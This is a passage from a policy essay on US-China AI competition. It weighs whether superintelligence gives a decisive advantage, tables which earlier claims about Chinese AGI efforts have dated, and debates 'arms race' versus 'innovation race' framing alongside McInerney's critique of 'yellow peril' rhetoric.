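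Some Chinese writers doubt that winning the contest is worth so much effort. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that huge spending on AI has so far raised productivity mainly in the technology sector. Sheehan told Thompson that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, but that he doubts superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, an idea he said nuclear specialists find very hard to accept. If he is right, being overtaken for a few months would be far less dangerous than Bessent says, and the United States could take more risks to reach an agreement.

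### Which claims have dated

Descriptions of Chinese AI go out of date quickly, and claims about companies have aged worse than claims about the state.

| Earlier claim | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| China has nothing to match ChatGPT (Chinese experts in the three-country interviews) | Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 models in an independent ranking in July 2026, according to Zhou | No |
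| Only American companies are racing to AGI (2025) | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba name AGI or superintelligence as a goal | No, and it was already too strong, since Liang called AGI his destination in a 2024 interview that Yao quotes |
| China's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near (2025) | *Qiushi* warns of an intelligence explosion but gives no date | Unclear |
| China has no national project to build AGI first (2025) | No public sign of one by early December 2026 | Yes, on the public evidence |
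| Chinese developers publish almost nothing about extreme risks | Tencent and DeepSeek have commissioned outside tests | Less true than it was |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main conclusion is therefore too broad. Some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI and want to catch up with American ones, but nobody has shown that the Chinese state is directing them to reach it first. American warnings about a secret Chinese national project also remain unsupported.

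### Arms race or innovation race

Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, argue that this competition should be called a geopolitical innovation race, not an arms race. States in an arms race build up weapons in response to each other, whereas companies develop most AI, largely for civilian customers, and governments compete over growth, skilled people and technological leadership. The term "innovation race" fits AI+ and the German interviewees' worries about markets very well. The choice of name may also affect policy, because two countries can both grow richer from innovation, while an arms race encourages secrecy and planning for the worst.

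Their critics can reply that the same AI model may be both a product and a weapon, so a military cannot ignore a rival's model just because it is sold commercially. Bessent defended the American lead as protection against Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and the most specific understanding to come out of Shenzhen concerned military operations. This is a good reason to keep "arms race" for cyberattack tools and autonomous weapons, but it doesn't justify applying the term to factory software or chatbots. The word "race" is also misleading in either phrase, because it suggests a finish line that economic competition does not have.

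Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race with China revives in technological form the "yellow peril", an old racist idea that East Asian peoples threaten Western civilisation. This framing makes the contest look like a clash of civilisations, and listeners become more likely to accept that China is dangerous without asking what its government or companies are doing.

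The strongest reply to McInerney is that people have good reasons, unrelated to race, to fear the Chinese government. It censors its citizens, has used surveillance technology against the Uyghurs, and threatens Taiwan. Amodei's argument is about authoritarian states, and he has warned that democracies could misuse AI as well. McInerney can accept all of this and still ask whether Americans apply the same standard to everyone. In the 1980s, Americans also warned that Japan, a democracy and an ally, would dominate computing, so autocracy cannot fully explain their alarm. Commercial rivalry might explain the alarm about Japan just as well as prejudice does. Comparing what Americans wrote about Japanese and European competitors of similar strength would help separate the two explanations.
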